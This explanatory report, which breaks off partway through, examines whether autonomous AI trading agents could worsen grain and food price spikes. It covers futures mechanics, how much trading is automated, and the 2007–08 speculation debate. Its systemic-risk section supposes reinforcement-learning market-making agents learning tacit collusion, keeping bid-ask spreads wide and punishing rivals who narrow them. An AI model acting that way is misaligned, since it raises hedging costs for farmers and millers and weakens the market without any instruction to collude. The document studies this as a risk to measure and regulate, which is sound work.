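# Autonomous Trading Agents and Food Prices: Judging and Limiting the Systemic Risk

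## Futures markets, food prices and trading agents

Grain futures markets are exchanges where farmers, merchants, millers and investors agree now on a price for grain to be delivered later. The best known is in Chicago, where grain futures have traded since the nineteenth century, and traders in many countries use its prices as a reference for their own deals. Computer programs have placed orders there for decades, but trading agents are newer. These are AI systems that choose and place orders to pursue a goal set by their user, without a person approving each order. The worry is that they could make food price spikes worse, by trading alike or by learning not to compete with one another. Whether that worry is sound depends largely on how the market works without them and how Chicago prices affect the price of bread elsewhere.

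### The wheat contract

A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of a commodity at a set price on a later date. A Chicago wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels, about 136 tonnes, according to *Chicago SRW Wheat Futures*, the specification from the exchange's owner, CME Group. The price moves in steps of a quarter of a cent per bushel, or $12.50 per contract. On 2 April 2025, CME Group's *Chicago SRW Wheat* page listed the contract for May delivery at 540.5 cents a bushel, so one contract covered wheat worth $27,025.

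Neither side pays that sum at the start. Each puts down a deposit, called the margin, and the exchange adds gains and subtracts losses every day. Corn, for example, also trades in 5,000-bushel contracts. Barchart's *Grains Futures Contract Specifications* (2024) shows that in May 2024 a trader needed $1,430 to open a corn contract and had to keep at least $1,300 in the account. Suppose the trader buys one contract with the minimum deposit and corn falls by three cents a bushel. The trader loses $150, the account drops to $1,280, and the broker asks for $150 to restore the opening balance. If the trader doesn't pay, the broker sells the contract. A small deposit therefore controls a large amount of grain, and a sharp price move forces some traders to buy or sell in the direction the price is already moving.

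Open interest is the number of futures contracts outstanding. If a miller buys ten contracts from a fund, and neither held any before, open interest rises by ten. If the miller later sells the ten to a newcomer, open interest does not change. It falls only when both sides of a trade are closing existing positions. Trading volume counts every contract traded during a session, so the same position can be counted many times as it changes hands. Shortly after noon on that April day, volume in May wheat stood at 46,474 contracts, equal to some 6.3 million tonnes.

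### Who trades, and how orders move the price

A hedger is a trader, such as a farmer or miller, who uses futures to offset the price risk of handling a commodity. For example, a miller who will need 50,000 bushels of wheat in the autumn might buy ten contracts now. If both the local price and the futures price rise by 60 cents a bushel, the miller pays $30,000 more for the grain and gains $30,000 on the futures. The two amounts rarely match exactly. If the local price rises by 70 cents and futures rise by 60, the gain on the futures is $5,000 less than the extra cost of the grain. Traders call this leftover exposure basis risk, and hedgers accept it because it is usually much smaller than the original price risk.

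Speculators have no such risk to offset and trade to profit from price changes. Index traders hold commodity futures, mostly as buyers, to track a published basket. They sell each contract before it expires and buy a later one, so they never take delivery of any wheat. Market makers trade with all of these groups, offering to buy at, say, 540.25 cents and to sell at 540.50, and earn the difference.

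When buyers keep coming, the market maker sells more and more wheat that it does not own, so it raises both quotes to attract sellers and slow the buying. It also raises them because the buyers may know something it does not. The resulting price change for a given net amount of buying or selling is called price impact. A simple version is Δp = λQ, where Q is net buying, Δp is the change in price, and λ is a number that grows when market makers pull back. Suppose, for illustration, that net buying of 1,000 contracts lifts wheat by two cents. Fifty funds that each buy 100 contracts in the same hour then lift it by ten cents. If 25 of them buy and 25 sell, the price hardly moves. Price impact therefore depends more on how many of the orders are on the same side than on how many traders or programs there are.

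People disagree about whether this outside money helps. *Agricultural Futures Contracts as Part of a Sustainable Investment Strategy* (2025), a paper from Baruch College in New York, defends commodity investing. It notes that traders settle less than 1 percent of futures contracts by delivery, so nearly every hedger has to trade out of the position before it expires and needs somebody to trade with. Farmers who have hedged also find it easier to borrow for seed and fertiliser. The paper argues that funds that follow a basket of commodities may even steady prices, because they periodically sell what has gone up and buy what has gone down.

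Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, takes nearly the opposite view. It estimates that four merchant houses handle some 75 to 90 percent of the world wheat trade and says they keep what they know about physical supplies to themselves. It argues that other traders therefore rely mostly on each other's behaviour, which amplifies price swings. Both accounts can be partly right. Speculators who respond to news about grain tend to push the price towards the level that supply and demand justify, while those who respond to other speculators may push it in any direction. Both kinds exist, so the dispute, which was fiercest after the food crisis of 2007–08, is about how much of each there is. Trading agents raise the same question of how much of their trading responds to grain and how much to prices that other agents have just moved.

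### From the futures price to the price of grain

The spot price is the price of the physical commodity for delivery now. Delivery ties it to the futures price when a contract expires. If wheat futures stood ten cents above spot in a contract's last days, a merchant could buy wheat, sell futures, deliver the wheat and keep the difference. If futures stood below spot, a miller could buy futures and take delivery of the wheat. Few people need to do either, because the possibility is enough to keep the two prices close. The exchange accepts several grades of wheat for delivery, some at a premium or discount, according to CME Group's *Wheat Futures and Options*.

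Storage has the same effect over longer periods. Let S be today's spot price, F today's price of futures for delivery in three months, and c the cost of storing and financing a bushel until then. As long as somebody has wheat and room to store it, F cannot stay much above S + c.

Suppose spot wheat is at 540 cents a bushel, storage and interest come to 20 cents, and a wave of buying drives the futures price to 580. A grain store owner who meant to sell this week can now earn more by keeping the wheat and selling futures against it. That locks in 580 − 540 − 20 = 20 cents a bushel, or $1,000 per contract, whatever happens to the price. As other owners do the same, millers find less wheat on offer and bid more for it, while the owners' selling pushes futures down, until the gap is back at 20 cents, with spot at perhaps 555 and futures at 575. Part of the rise in futures has then passed into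 the spot price, and more wheat is in storage than before.

In practice the spot price can move faster than this, because many grain merchants quote it as the futures price plus or minus a local difference. A jump in Chicago futures can change a country grain store's offer the same morning. But if the new price is higher than supply and demand justify, users buy a little less and the unsold grain goes into storage. So a lasting price rise that starts in the futures market should increase stocks, whereas a bad harvest reduces them. Growing stocks are not conclusive evidence, because governments also build stocks when they fear shortages, and statisticians have trouble measuring how much grain farmers store.

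The link between spot and futures prices is weaker when the spot price is the higher of the two, because nobody can bring next year's wheat forward to this year. Once grain stores are nearly empty, the spot price can climb far above the futures price, and no trade can close the gap.

### Why small shortages raise prices so much

People do not eat much less bread when wheat gets dearer, and farmers cannot grow more until the next season. Economists measure such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in quantity for a 1 percent change in price. Suppose that a 1 percent price rise brings out 0.10 percent more supply and cuts consumption by 0.05 percent. Each 1 percent on the price then closes 0.15 percent of any gap between the two. To close a gap of 3 percent, the price has to rise by

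3 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) = 20 percent.

At that price, farmers supply 2 percent more and consumers use 1 percent less, which covers the 3 percent shortfall. Before the next harvest, however, farmers can supply almost nothing extra. If only consumers respond, with an elasticity of 0.05, the same shortfall raises the price by 60 percent, though the formula is rough for changes that large.

Grain stocks can limit the price rise. If owners release enough grain to cover two of the missing three percentage points, only one point remains, and the price rises by about 7 percent instead of 20. If stocks are already low, they cannot make up the shortfall in this way. This is why harvest failures of similar size can pass almost unnoticed in one year and cause a crisis in another.

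Grain stocks currently provide a fairly large buffer against poor harvests. In June 2026 the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) expected world wheat output to fall by 3.8 percent to 810.9 million tonnes, with a drop of 21.3 percent in the United States, according to its *Global food commodity market trends face rising geopolitical and weather risks* (2026). Without stocks, the elasticities above imply a price rise of about 25 percent. But the forecast reported in Farming News' *FAO Food Price Index broadly stable in May* (2026) put world cereal stocks at 31.7 percent of a year's use, or nearly four months' worth. FAO's *Global food commodity supplies remain generally ample, but risks are mounting* (2026) forecasts that stocks will grow by another 1.8 percent, but largely because wheat is piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where export disruptions hold back shipments.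 That wheat is of limited use to an importer who needs a cargo next month.

The same arithmetic gives the amount of grain that would have to go into storage during a speculative price rise. To hold wheat 20 percent above its justified price for long enough that farmers respond, owners would have to store about 3 percent of the crop, or 24 million tonnes. Within a single season, when only consumers respond, they would have to store 1 percent, or 8 million tonnes, which is small enough to be hidden by revisions to world stock estimates. Low elasticities therefore make it easier for speculation to move food prices and harder to find evidence that it has.

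They also make any particular spike harder to interpret. Food prices rose by up to 28 percent in the first months of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Clingendael quotes the UN Special Rapporteur on the Right to Food, who blamed speculation because exports fell short by only some 7 million tonnes, less than 1 percent of the world crop. On the elasticities used here, a 1 percent loss justifies a price rise of 7 percent, or 20 percent if farmers cannot respond in time, so part of the increase does seem unexplained. But nobody knew in March 2022 that the loss would be so small. Russia and Ukraine together had supplied about 12 percent of the calories traded worldwide, and a buyer who feared losing much of that had good reason to pay more. The unexplained part could reflect speculation, precaution, or both.

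### From world prices to household food

Wheat at 540.5 cents a bushel costs about $199 a tonne. A country that imports a million tonnes pays about $199 million before freight, and a 20 percent price rise adds about $40 million. If the dollar also rises 10 percent against the local currency, the import bill in that currency rises by 32 percent in total.

Only part of a rise in commodity prices reaches shoppers, and it arrives late. *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2025* (FAO, 2025) reports that in the last big surge, world food commodity prices peaked in March 2022, but food price inflation in the median country did not peak until January 2023, at 13.6 percent. Higher farm commodity and energy prices explain 47 percent of food inflation at its peak in the United States and 35 percent in the euro area. Wages, exchange rates and retailers' pricing account for the rest.

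Food price shocks hit poor countries harder, and these countries have fewer resources to absorb them. Food inflation in low-income countries reached 30 percent in May 2023. Most households there, including most smallholders, buy more food than they sell. If food prices rise 20 percent, a family that spends half its income on food loses 10 percent of its income, while a family that spends a tenth loses 2 percent. World grain prices fell after March 2022, but the dollar rose, and weaker local currencies kept consumers in countries such as Malawi, Zambia and Bangladesh from getting the full benefit.

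According to Clingendael, a poor state's grain board has little working capital, so it buys in small lots, pays more freight per tonne and attracts few bidders. It cannot afford large stocks, so it cannot wait for a better price. When foreign currency runs short, the country also imports less fertiliser, and the next harvest suffers. In 2026, disruption in the Strait of Hormuz raised the price of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, by 46 percent in a single month, according to the World Bank's *Food and Nutrition Security Update 122* (2026).

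FAO finds that when food prices go up by 10 percent, moderate or severe food insecurity tends to increase by 3.5 percent, and wasting (dangerously low weight for height) among children under five by 2.7 to 4.3 percent. Even small percentage increases affect many people because food insecurity is already widespread. FAO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026) estimates that about 645 million people went hungry in 2025, and that moderate or severe food insecurity affected 56.6 percent of Africa's population, compared with 8.7 percent in Northern America and Europe.

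World food prices in late 2026 are high but not extreme. FAO's monthly index of food commodity prices (FAO, 2026) stood at 132.0 points in November, 5.4 percent higher than a year before. It was still 17.6 percent below its March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). The world's food import bill reached a record $2.22 trillion in 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to hunger. FAO attributed the increase mainly to coffee and cocoa, which rich countries buy, and the farming news site Agriland reported that the cost of importing cereals had fallen.

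Not all food inflation in poor countries comes from futures trading in Chicago. In the Food Security Portal's *Food Prices are Likely to Remain High and Volatile*, Rob Vos of the International Food Policy Research Institute points to war in Sudan and South Sudan and to governments' own monetary policies, causes that would remain even if futures markets worked perfectly.

### Three kinds of automated trader

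The programs that trade in these markets differ in where their decisions come from, and this affects how they could go wrong.

A fixed-rule algorithm follows rules a programmer wrote, such as buying ten contracts whenever wheat closes above its average of the past 20 days, or splitting a large order into small pieces and spreading them over an afternoon. Anyone with the code can work out in advance what it will do with a given set of prices. Such programs can still cause trouble together if many firms use similar rules. But a person made the choices in them, so they are not trading agents in the sense used here.

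Reinforcement learning trains a program by having it try actions and repeat those that earned more reward. A trading agent trained this way observes the current price, its own position and perhaps the orders waiting in the market. It then buys, sells or does nothing, and receives a score, usually its profit. Over many thousands of rounds, mostly in a simulated market, training adjusts the agent towards the actions that scored well. Because the designer chooses how to score the agent but doesn't write its trading rules, it can learn to hold back from competition if that raises its score, without any instruction in the code to do so.

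An LLM agent makes decisions using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Software around the model gives it the user's instructions, the account's position, recent prices and other information, such as the latest government crop report, all as text. The model writes a decision, and the software turns it into an order and includes the outcome in the next round's text. Such an agent can use news that a rule based only on prices could not. Its decisions also depend on how the developer trained the model, and thousands of users may be renting the same model with instructions that differ only in wording.

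These categories overlap. A firm can take a language model and train it further by reinforcement learning on trading profits. A user can also ask a language model to write a fixed trading rule, then run the rule without the model. No AI is trading in that case, but everyone who asked the same model may be running similar code.

### Systemic risk, and two routes to it

Systemic risk is the risk that failures or reactions spread until a whole market no longer works. A grain futures market works when hedgers can pass on price risk at a bearable cost and the price reflects the supply of grain and the demand for it. After a poor harvest, a high price leads livestock farmers to feed less wheat and growers to plant more, so a high price alone is not a failure.

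In a breakdown, by contrast, a burst of buying would raise the price, and traders who had sold futures would face margin calls. Brokers would buy back the contracts of those who could not pay, raising the price again. Market makers, unsure what was happening, would widen the gap between their buying and selling prices and offer to trade smaller amounts, so each further order would move the market more. Hedgers would then find that cover cost too much or needed more margin than they could borrow. Grain merchants who could not hedge would stop offering farmers a price for the next harvest, spreading the disruption beyond the exchange.

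How long a price spike lasts matters as much as how high it goes. A spike of minutes can ruin a trader on thin margin, but it is too short for anyone to reroute a ship or refill a grain store, and an importer who buys a week later pays the price at that time. It can still hurt food buyers indirectly if it permanently scares off market makers or hedgers. A spike of months lasts long enough for owners to hold grain back, for grain boards to run out of stocks and have to buy, and for the higher cost to reach shop prices. A pause in trading may stop a spike of minutes, while a position limit, which caps the number of contracts one trader may hold or control, is aimed at the large holdings that might sustain a longer one.

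Trading agents could cause such events by two suspected routes. The first is correlated behaviour, in which agents make the same decisions or errors at the same time without having agreed to. Suppose 500 accounts use agents that run on one language model, and the model misreads a figure for wheat stocks in a new crop report as a sharp fall. All 500 buy within seconds. Each order is trivial and no user has done anything wrong, but the combined buying pushes up the price. If the misreading is soon corrected, the spike lasts only minutes. A lasting bias shared by the agents, such as a habit of reading every drought story as a reason to buy, could in principle contribute to a longer spike.

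Tacit collusion means that rivals keep profits above the competitive level without an agreement, because each would punish a deviation. For example, two market-making agents might both quote wheat with a gap of one cent a bushel between their buying and selling prices, where competition would reduce it to a quarter of a cent. Whenever one narrows its gap, the other narrows further for a while and both lose money, so both learn to keep the gap wide. The miller with ten contracts then pays $500 to get in and out of the hedge, instead of $125. This raises no alarm and causes no price spike, but it may drive some hedgers away and leave the market less able to absorb the next burst of one-sided orders. Agents that sell physical grain could affect food prices more directly, because the price they keep high is the price of the food itself.

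## Finding out how much trading is done by autonomous agents

No official figure exists for the share of grain futures trading done by autonomous agents, so an assessor has to estimate it as A × g, where A is the share done by computer programs of any kind and g is the fraction of that trading done by agents rather than fixed-rule algorithms. US regulators have published A, though not recently, but hardly anyone outside the trading firms knows g. If A is 60 percent, the agents' share is 1.2 percent when g is 2 percent and 18 percent when g is 30 percent, and an assessor cannot tell these two cases apart using public data.

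The assessor also has to choose between measuring the agents' share of trading volume and their share of open positions. A program that buys ten contracts and sells them again, twenty times a day, adds 400 contracts to trading volume and nothing to open interest at the close. Volume is the better guide for a price spike that lasts minutes, because who is sending orders at that moment matters most, while positions matter more for a spike that lasts months. The published data give the volume traded by machines and the positions held by each type of trader, but not the positions held by machines.

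### How much trading is automated

Two analysts at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, used CME Group's transaction records to measure how much trading volume came from programs. Their paper, *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), is the second update of a 2015 study. The automated share of volume in grain and oilseed futures rose from 49.0 percent in the two years to October 2016 to 55.2 percent in the two years to October 2018. In livestock futures, it rose from 45.8 to 59.5 percent.

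| Futures contract | Automated share of volume, 2014–16 | Automated share of volume, 2016–18 | Volume with a program on at least one side, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 45.7% | 52.5% | 75.9% |
| Soybeans | 47.9% | 53.3% | 76.5% |
| Wheat | 53.1% | 62.2% | 85.1% |
| Live cattle | 46.1% | 60.4% | 83.7% |

The last two columns differ because every trade has a buyer and a seller, and the automated share counts each side separately. In wheat, programs were on both sides of 39.2 percent of the volume and on one side of another 45.9 percent. The automated share in the table is 39.2 plus half of 45.9, or 62.2 percent. Adding the two figures in full gives 85.1 percent, the share of volume with a program on at least one side.

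Other published figures are higher. Gizmodo reported on a study by another CFTC office that found at least 70 percent of trades were automated in seven of eight markets, including grains. The exception was livestock. The offices may have counted differently. For example, if programs trade in smaller lots than people do, their share of trades will be higher than their share of contracts.

Most of the growth in automated trading came from large accounts. Haynes and Roberts call an account large on any day when it makes at least 0.5 percent of a product's volume. Only 713 corn accounts qualified as large at any time in the second period, compared with some 65,000 small ones, yet the large accounts produced half of all corn volume. Their automated trading grew from 24.9 to 31.9 percent of the total, while that of small accounts stayed near 20 percent. An assessor could therefore learn what drives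 half of corn trading by questioning the owners of those 713 accounts.

These figures, apparently the latest the CFTC has published, end in October 2018, before anyone could let a large language model run a trading account. The automated share is probably higher now, but extending the trend would not give a reliable estimate. Wheat's share rose about nine percentage points in two years, and at that pace it would have reached 99 percent by late 2026. The share in currency futures, which automated much earlier, rose less than two points, to 84.4 percent in the second period, which suggests that growth slows as the share gets high.

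### What the automated flag records

Haynes and Roberts could separate programs from people because each electronic order in Chicago carries a flag marking it as manual or automated. CME Group has required the flag on its main order connection since June 2011. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an automated order as one that a computer generates or routes without human intervention. A manual order is one that a person enters directly and that goes to the exchange immediately and in full.

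The flag therefore shows how an order reached the exchange, not who decided to trade. Suppose a miller's purchasing manager decides to buy 200 wheat contracts and has a program enter the order in small pieces over the afternoon. CME Group treats those smaller orders as automated because the program generates each one. They get the same flag value as orders from a reinforcement-learning agent that chose the direction, size and timing itself. Orders from a 1990s moving-average rule would get that value too.

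The flag can also miss AI influence. If a thousand people ask the same chatbot whether to buy corn and type in what it recommends, their orders are manual. No trading agent is involved, since a person approved each order, but the orders could be as similar as those placed by trading agents.

Even if firms fill in the flag correctly, the automated share is only an upper limit on trading by autonomous agents, because it includes all of their orders along with a great deal of trading that has nothing to do with AI.

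Besides the flag, the exchange has an account number for each order and an identifier for the person or team operating the system. Firms must also keep records of every message for at least five years, timestamped to the millisecond or better. Investigators can use these to trace an order to a desk and ask what made the decision, but they can do this for only one desk at a time, and only after someone decides to investigate.

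### The live cattle dispute

Ranchers had a similar argument with the exchange before language models could trade. In January 2016 the National Cattlemen's Beef Association complained to CME Group that high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, was making live cattle futures too volatile for ranchers to hedge with. CME Group set up a joint working group with the association and shortened the livestock trading day. Markets Media (2017) relayed a *Financial Times* report that farmers and ranchers still thought automation was undermining the market's usefulness.

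The CFTC figures support part of the ranchers' account. Automated trading in live cattle grew by 14 percentage points between the two periods, and practically all of the growth came from large accounts, whose automated trading went from 30.9 to 45.0 percent of volume. The market also got faster. Of the orders that sat waiting until another trader filled them, about 8 percent waited less than a tenth of a second in the first period and about 12 percent in the second. In corn the later figure was 6 percent, and in the main US stock index contract 22 percent. (These waiting times depend on both traders, so they are a rough measure of how fast either one is.)

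None of this shows that fast programs made cattle prices more volatile. Cattle prices had fallen steeply in 2015, and falling markets are often volatile. Total volume in live cattle also rose by 23 percent between the periods, which is hard to reconcile with hedgers and others abandoning the contract, although the extra volume may be programs trading with each other. To settle the question, a researcher would have to compare price swings after similar cattle news at times of more and less automated trading. The order records make this comparison possible for high-frequency trading but not for trading agents, because nothing in the records separates agents from other programs.

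### Who holds the positions

The main public source on positions is the Commitments of Traders report. It breaks down each Tuesday's open interest in every market where at least 20 traders hold positions above a reporting threshold, according to the CFTC's *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions*. The more detailed version, such as the CFTC's *Disaggregated Commitments of Traders* (2024) for corn, sorts large traders into four categories:

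- Producers, merchants, processors and users handle the grain itself, and most of them are hedgers.
- Swap dealers are mostly banks that sell clients private contracts tied to commodity prices and offset the risk with futures. Much index money arrives this way.
- Managed money covers hedge funds and other professional managers trading for clients.
- Other reportables are large traders who fit none of these descriptions.

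For each category, the report gives contracts bought and contracts sold. For swap dealers, managed money and other reportables, it also gives positions that offset each other across delivery months. Traders below the threshold appear only as a remainder.

The categories are based on a trader's business, so they do not help estimate A or g. A grain merchant that lets an agent run its hedging is still classed as a merchant, and a fund where people make every decision is in the same category as a fund run by language models. If managed money buys 30,000 wheat contracts in a week, the report cannot show whether forty managers decided independently or forty copies of one model produced the same decision.

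The report also arrives late. Tuesday's positions normally come out on Friday afternoon, and holidays can lengthen the wait. The positions of 24 November 2026 appeared on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Thanksgiving Shifted CFTC’s Weekly COT Report to Nov. 30*, 2026). In June 2026 the National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA), the US grain trade's main body, backed a CFTC review of the report (NGFA, 2026). It wanted the report published twice a week with a shorter delay, and a look at what other market data the CFTC could use, with traders kept anonymous (Grain Journal).

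The CFTC agreed to the first two. On 27 October its chairman, Michael Selig, announced that the Commitments of Traders report would come out twice a week by the end of 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC to Double Commitments of Traders Report Frequency by End of 2026*, 2026). The delay will fall from three days to two, according to *CFTC to publish commitment of traders report bi-weekly after agricultural market feedback* (Srinivasan, 2026). A Chinese news report, *CFTC宣布重大调整* (东方财富网, 2026), gives the new publication days as Wednesday and Friday, starting in December.

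That will help anyone watching positions build up over several weeks, but it does little to help detect a burst of similar orders. If 500 agents buy wheat at ten in the morning and sell it by noon, the CFTC's next count will miss their positions, however soon the CFTC publishes it.

### Evidence of agents in live use

Launches by retail brokers are the best-dated evidence that trading agents are in use outside research. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists several within about four months. The broker Public began rolling out its Agents product on 31 March 2026. Robinhood opened share trading to customers' AI agents on 27 May, added options soon afterwards and said on 1 July that cryptocurrencies would be next. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced an agent tool on 11 June, and SoFi launched a product called Composer later that month.

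A launch shows that customers can connect an agent, but not how many have done so, how much money the agents control or how often they trade. A broker advertising a new product has little reason to publish these figures if they are low. These launches also involve shares, options and cryptocurrencies, not grain futures. Agents can still affect grain futures indirectly, because some funds that trade like shares hold wheat or corn futures. An agent that buys such a fund can cause it to buy futures, but the futures order comes from the fund and does not identify the agent.

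Even the broker may not know what is placing the orders. Robinhood treats connected agents as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them. In June, seven members of the US House of Representatives asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, how it would police such products. Finder reports that one of their concerns was that agents with similar training data could end up making the same trades.

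Research on trading agents is plentiful, but it is a poor measure of how much they are used. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system that produced trades, whether on past prices, in simulation, on a benchmark or live. Only 47 of those 80 explicitly accounted for transaction costs. Another survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), confirms that some language-model agents place orders with real money. It also gives a reason to distrust advertised returns, which is that a model tested on old prices may have read about what happened next during its training. In one study the survey covers, the agents' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by 51 to 62 percent once the test moved past the end of the training data. A fund that advertises AI might therefore test its agent properly and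 decide not to deploy it.

Hedge funds and grain merchants matter more for food prices than retail customers do, since they hold large positions in the futures themselves. They are also harder to observe. The best account of this difficulty comes from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a US non-profit that had a seat on a CFTC advisory panel on AI. In 2024 the panel struggled to determine whether and how CFTC-regulated firms were using AI, and it drew its examples mostly from academic papers because firms did not disclose their models. It recommended that CFTC staff ask the firms.

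Because the firms are secretive, they could be using agents heavily or hardly at all. There is evidence that agents trade shares and cryptocurrencies with real money, and that they could trade grain, but not enough to say what percentage of trading they do in any food market. An assessor who needs a percentage should use a range and state what was assumed about g.

### Data that would close the gap

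In 2015 the CFTC proposed to designate certain trading firms as automated traders and to impose risk controls on them, as well as on exchanges and brokers. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) ended that plan. The designation would have identified some of the firms behind A, though not the models behind g.

Regulators would learn more if each order also carried a label, alongside the manual or automated flag, for what made the decision (a person, a fixed rule, a trained agent or a language model). For the last two, the label could include the model's name and version. Suppose 500 accounts each hold 20 wheat contracts. Each account looks negligible, and the Commitments of Traders report may include them only in its remainder. If the regulator could see from the labels that all 500 run on one model and are all buyers, it would know that they amount to a single bet on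 10,000 contracts, or about 1.4 million tonnes of wheat.

The label would have to be quite detailed. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now trading. They say a reviewer also needs the instructions the model received, the inputs it used, the reason and authorisation for each order, and any human intervention. None of the studies they surveyed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Most of this information would be better kept in the firm's own files, with a reference number linking it to the order.

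Labels also depend on users being honest and well informed. A retail customer may not know which model a service runs on, and a firm that asked a language model to write a fixed rule could truthfully label its orders as rule-based. IATP suggested requiring AI providers to register with the CFTC and report which exchanges, brokers and traders use their models. These reports would cover customers who don't know which model they use, but they would give the number of clients without their trading volumes or positions, and they would miss firms that run a downloaded model on their own machines.

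The CFTC could make the quickest improvement without either scheme, by repeating the Haynes and Roberts count with current data and sending the owners of the largest automated accounts a short questionnaire on what makes their trading decisions. The new count would replace the 2018 value of A. Weighting the questionnaire answers by volume would give a first estimate of g for the part of the market where most automated trading takes place. Small accounts, where retail agents would show up first, would still need the label.

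## Testing whether speculators caused the 2007–08 food price spike

Nobody can yet observe how trading agents affect grain prices, so the nearest evidence comes from the last big group of newcomers to these markets. Between 2003 and 2008, pension funds, endowments and other institutions put large sums into commodity indexes, and by 2008 grain prices had more than doubled. Economists have since tested whether the index money caused the price rise. Although they have better data than anyone now has on agents, they still disagree about the size of the effect. An assessor can learn from this case which tests to run, and that some of them may reveal little.

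### The price rise and the charge against index traders

In Chicago, wheat futures rose from $3.46 a bushel on 3 January 2006 to $8.96 on 15 April 2008, and corn futures rose from $2.20 to $6.06, according to Irwin, Sanders and Merrin in *Devil or Angel?* (2009). Wheat rose 159 percent, corn 175 percent and rice 168 percent. A country that imported a million tonnes of wheat had to pay about $200 million more than before.

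*When Speculation Matters* (Robles, Torero and von Braun, 2009) reports that some donors defaulted on food aid contracts and that the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, struggled to get grain quickly enough. *Does the Masters Hypothesis Explain Recent Food Price Spikes?* (Irwin, 2012) quotes Joachim von Braun as saying that the food price spikes of those years had killed thousands of people.

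Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager who did not trade commodity futures himself, blamed index traders for the spike before a US Senate committee in May 2008. In *Testimony of Michael W. Masters* (2008), he calculated that money in commodity index strategies had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008, while the prices of the 25 commodities in the indexes had risen by an average of 183 percent. In his account, an institution that decides to put, say, 2 percent of its portfolio into commodities buys as many contracts as that sum requires, whatever the price. This raises futures prices, and spot prices follow because grain merchants base their prices on the futures market. The rise then attracts more institutional buyers.

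Masters described the result as hoarding. He estimated that index traders held futures on 1.3 billion bushels of wheat, enough to supply every American for two years. Irwin and his colleague Dwight Sanders later named the argument the Masters hypothesis. It has a strong form, in which index buying was a main cause of the price rise, and a weak form, in which index buying added to a rise that had other causes. Much of the later disagreement comes from people testing one form and drawing conclusions about the other.

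The dollar figures overstate the growth in buying because they also rise with prices. Twenty times the money, at prices 2.83 times as high, buys about seven times as many contracts, which is still a large increase. But the comparison with hoarding is misleading, since a futures contract takes no wheat off the market. For the spot price to stay high, someone has to store grain, and Irwin and colleagues found no evidence that index funds did.

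Money flowing into futures can raise the price even though every buyer has a seller, because the seller may want a higher price, an effect known as price impact. Irwin and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because buyers and sellers are matched, these flows need not move the price at all. They themselves accept that index buying could matter if other traders mistake it for a sign that somebody knows of a coming shortage. Irwin adds two more possibilities. The market may be too thin to absorb the orders, or index traders may be so large that betting against them is dangerous even for someone who is sure the price is wrong. The hypothesis is therefore possible in theory, and only evidence can settle whether it is true.

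### What else was raising prices

Any test has to allow for several other causes. Stocks of corn, wheat and soybeans fell sharply from 2005 through 2007. Bad weather cut some harvests, and incomes in China, India and other developing countries were growing.

The United States was also turning more corn into fuel than ever before. A 2005 law required the use of 7.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year by 2012, and a 2007 law raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022 (Tang and Xiong, 2012, *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities*). A bushel of corn yields roughly 2.7 gallons, so the 2005 target alone required about 2.8 billion bushels a year, or about 70 million tonnes. Under the elasticities used earlier, each additional 1 percent of the world crop used for fuel raises the price by about 7 percent.

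Ethanol also ties corn to oil. If higher petrol prices raise the ethanol price by 50 cents a gallon, a distillery can pay about $1.35 more for a bushel of corn and be no worse off. Livestock farmers then have to match that bid, and some switch to wheat. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Gilbert and Pfuderer (2013), in *The Financialization of Food Commodity Markets*, measured how closely monthly changes in 19 food prices followed the oil price after controlling for share prices. The average correlation was 0.02 in 2000–06 and 0.31 in 2007–11. The average correlation with share prices, after controlling for oil, rose only from 0.05 to 0.11.

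Governments made the price spike worse. Robles and colleagues say that dozens of countries restricted grain exports. Suppose the world grows 100 tonnes of rice and only seven are exported. If a country that supplies one of the seven bans exports, the harvest is unchanged, but importers lose a seventh of what they buy abroad. They bid against each other for the other six, the world price jumps, and other exporters ban exports too, to protect their own consumers. When so little of a crop is traded, its world price can spike severely with hardly any change in the amount of food in the world.

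Economists disagree about these causes as well. Gilbert (2010), in *How to Understand High Food Prices*, sees little direct evidence that biofuel demand was the main cause. He thinks factors common to many markets explain farm price booms better than problems in individual markets do. He also thinks index investment was the main channel through which macroeconomic and monetary conditions affected food prices in 2007–08. On this view, index traders affected food prices, but the underlying causes began outside the grain market.

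The shares of the price spike attributed to each cause can add up to more than the whole, because the causes multiply one another's effects. Suppose ethanol takes 2 percent of the grain supply, a bad harvest takes another 1 percent, and grain stores are empty. Supply falls short by 3 percent and the price rises by 20 percent. Without the ethanol, the price would have risen by 7 percent, so ethanol accounts for 13 points of the rise. With enough grain in store to cover two of the three missing points, the price would also have risen by 7 percent, so low stocks account for 13 points too. By the same method, the harvest accounts for 7 points, which brings the total to 33 points for a 20-point rise. Any estimate of the share caused by export bans, biofuels or speculators therefore depends on which other causes it took as fixed, and readers need to know those to interpret it.

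### Did the buying come before the price rise?

The simplest test compares when index traders bought with when prices rose. According to Irwin, their long positions in corn and Chicago wheat nearly tripled between 2004 and 2006, but the wheat price hardly changed between January 2004 and May 2006. Index traders bought much less during the price spike. According to figures in Gilbert and Pfuderer, index traders' net position in Chicago wheat fell 10 percent, from 199,467 contracts in June 2006 to 179,228 in June 2008. Their net position in corn rose 2 percent, and only their position in soybeans grew a lot, by 48 percent.

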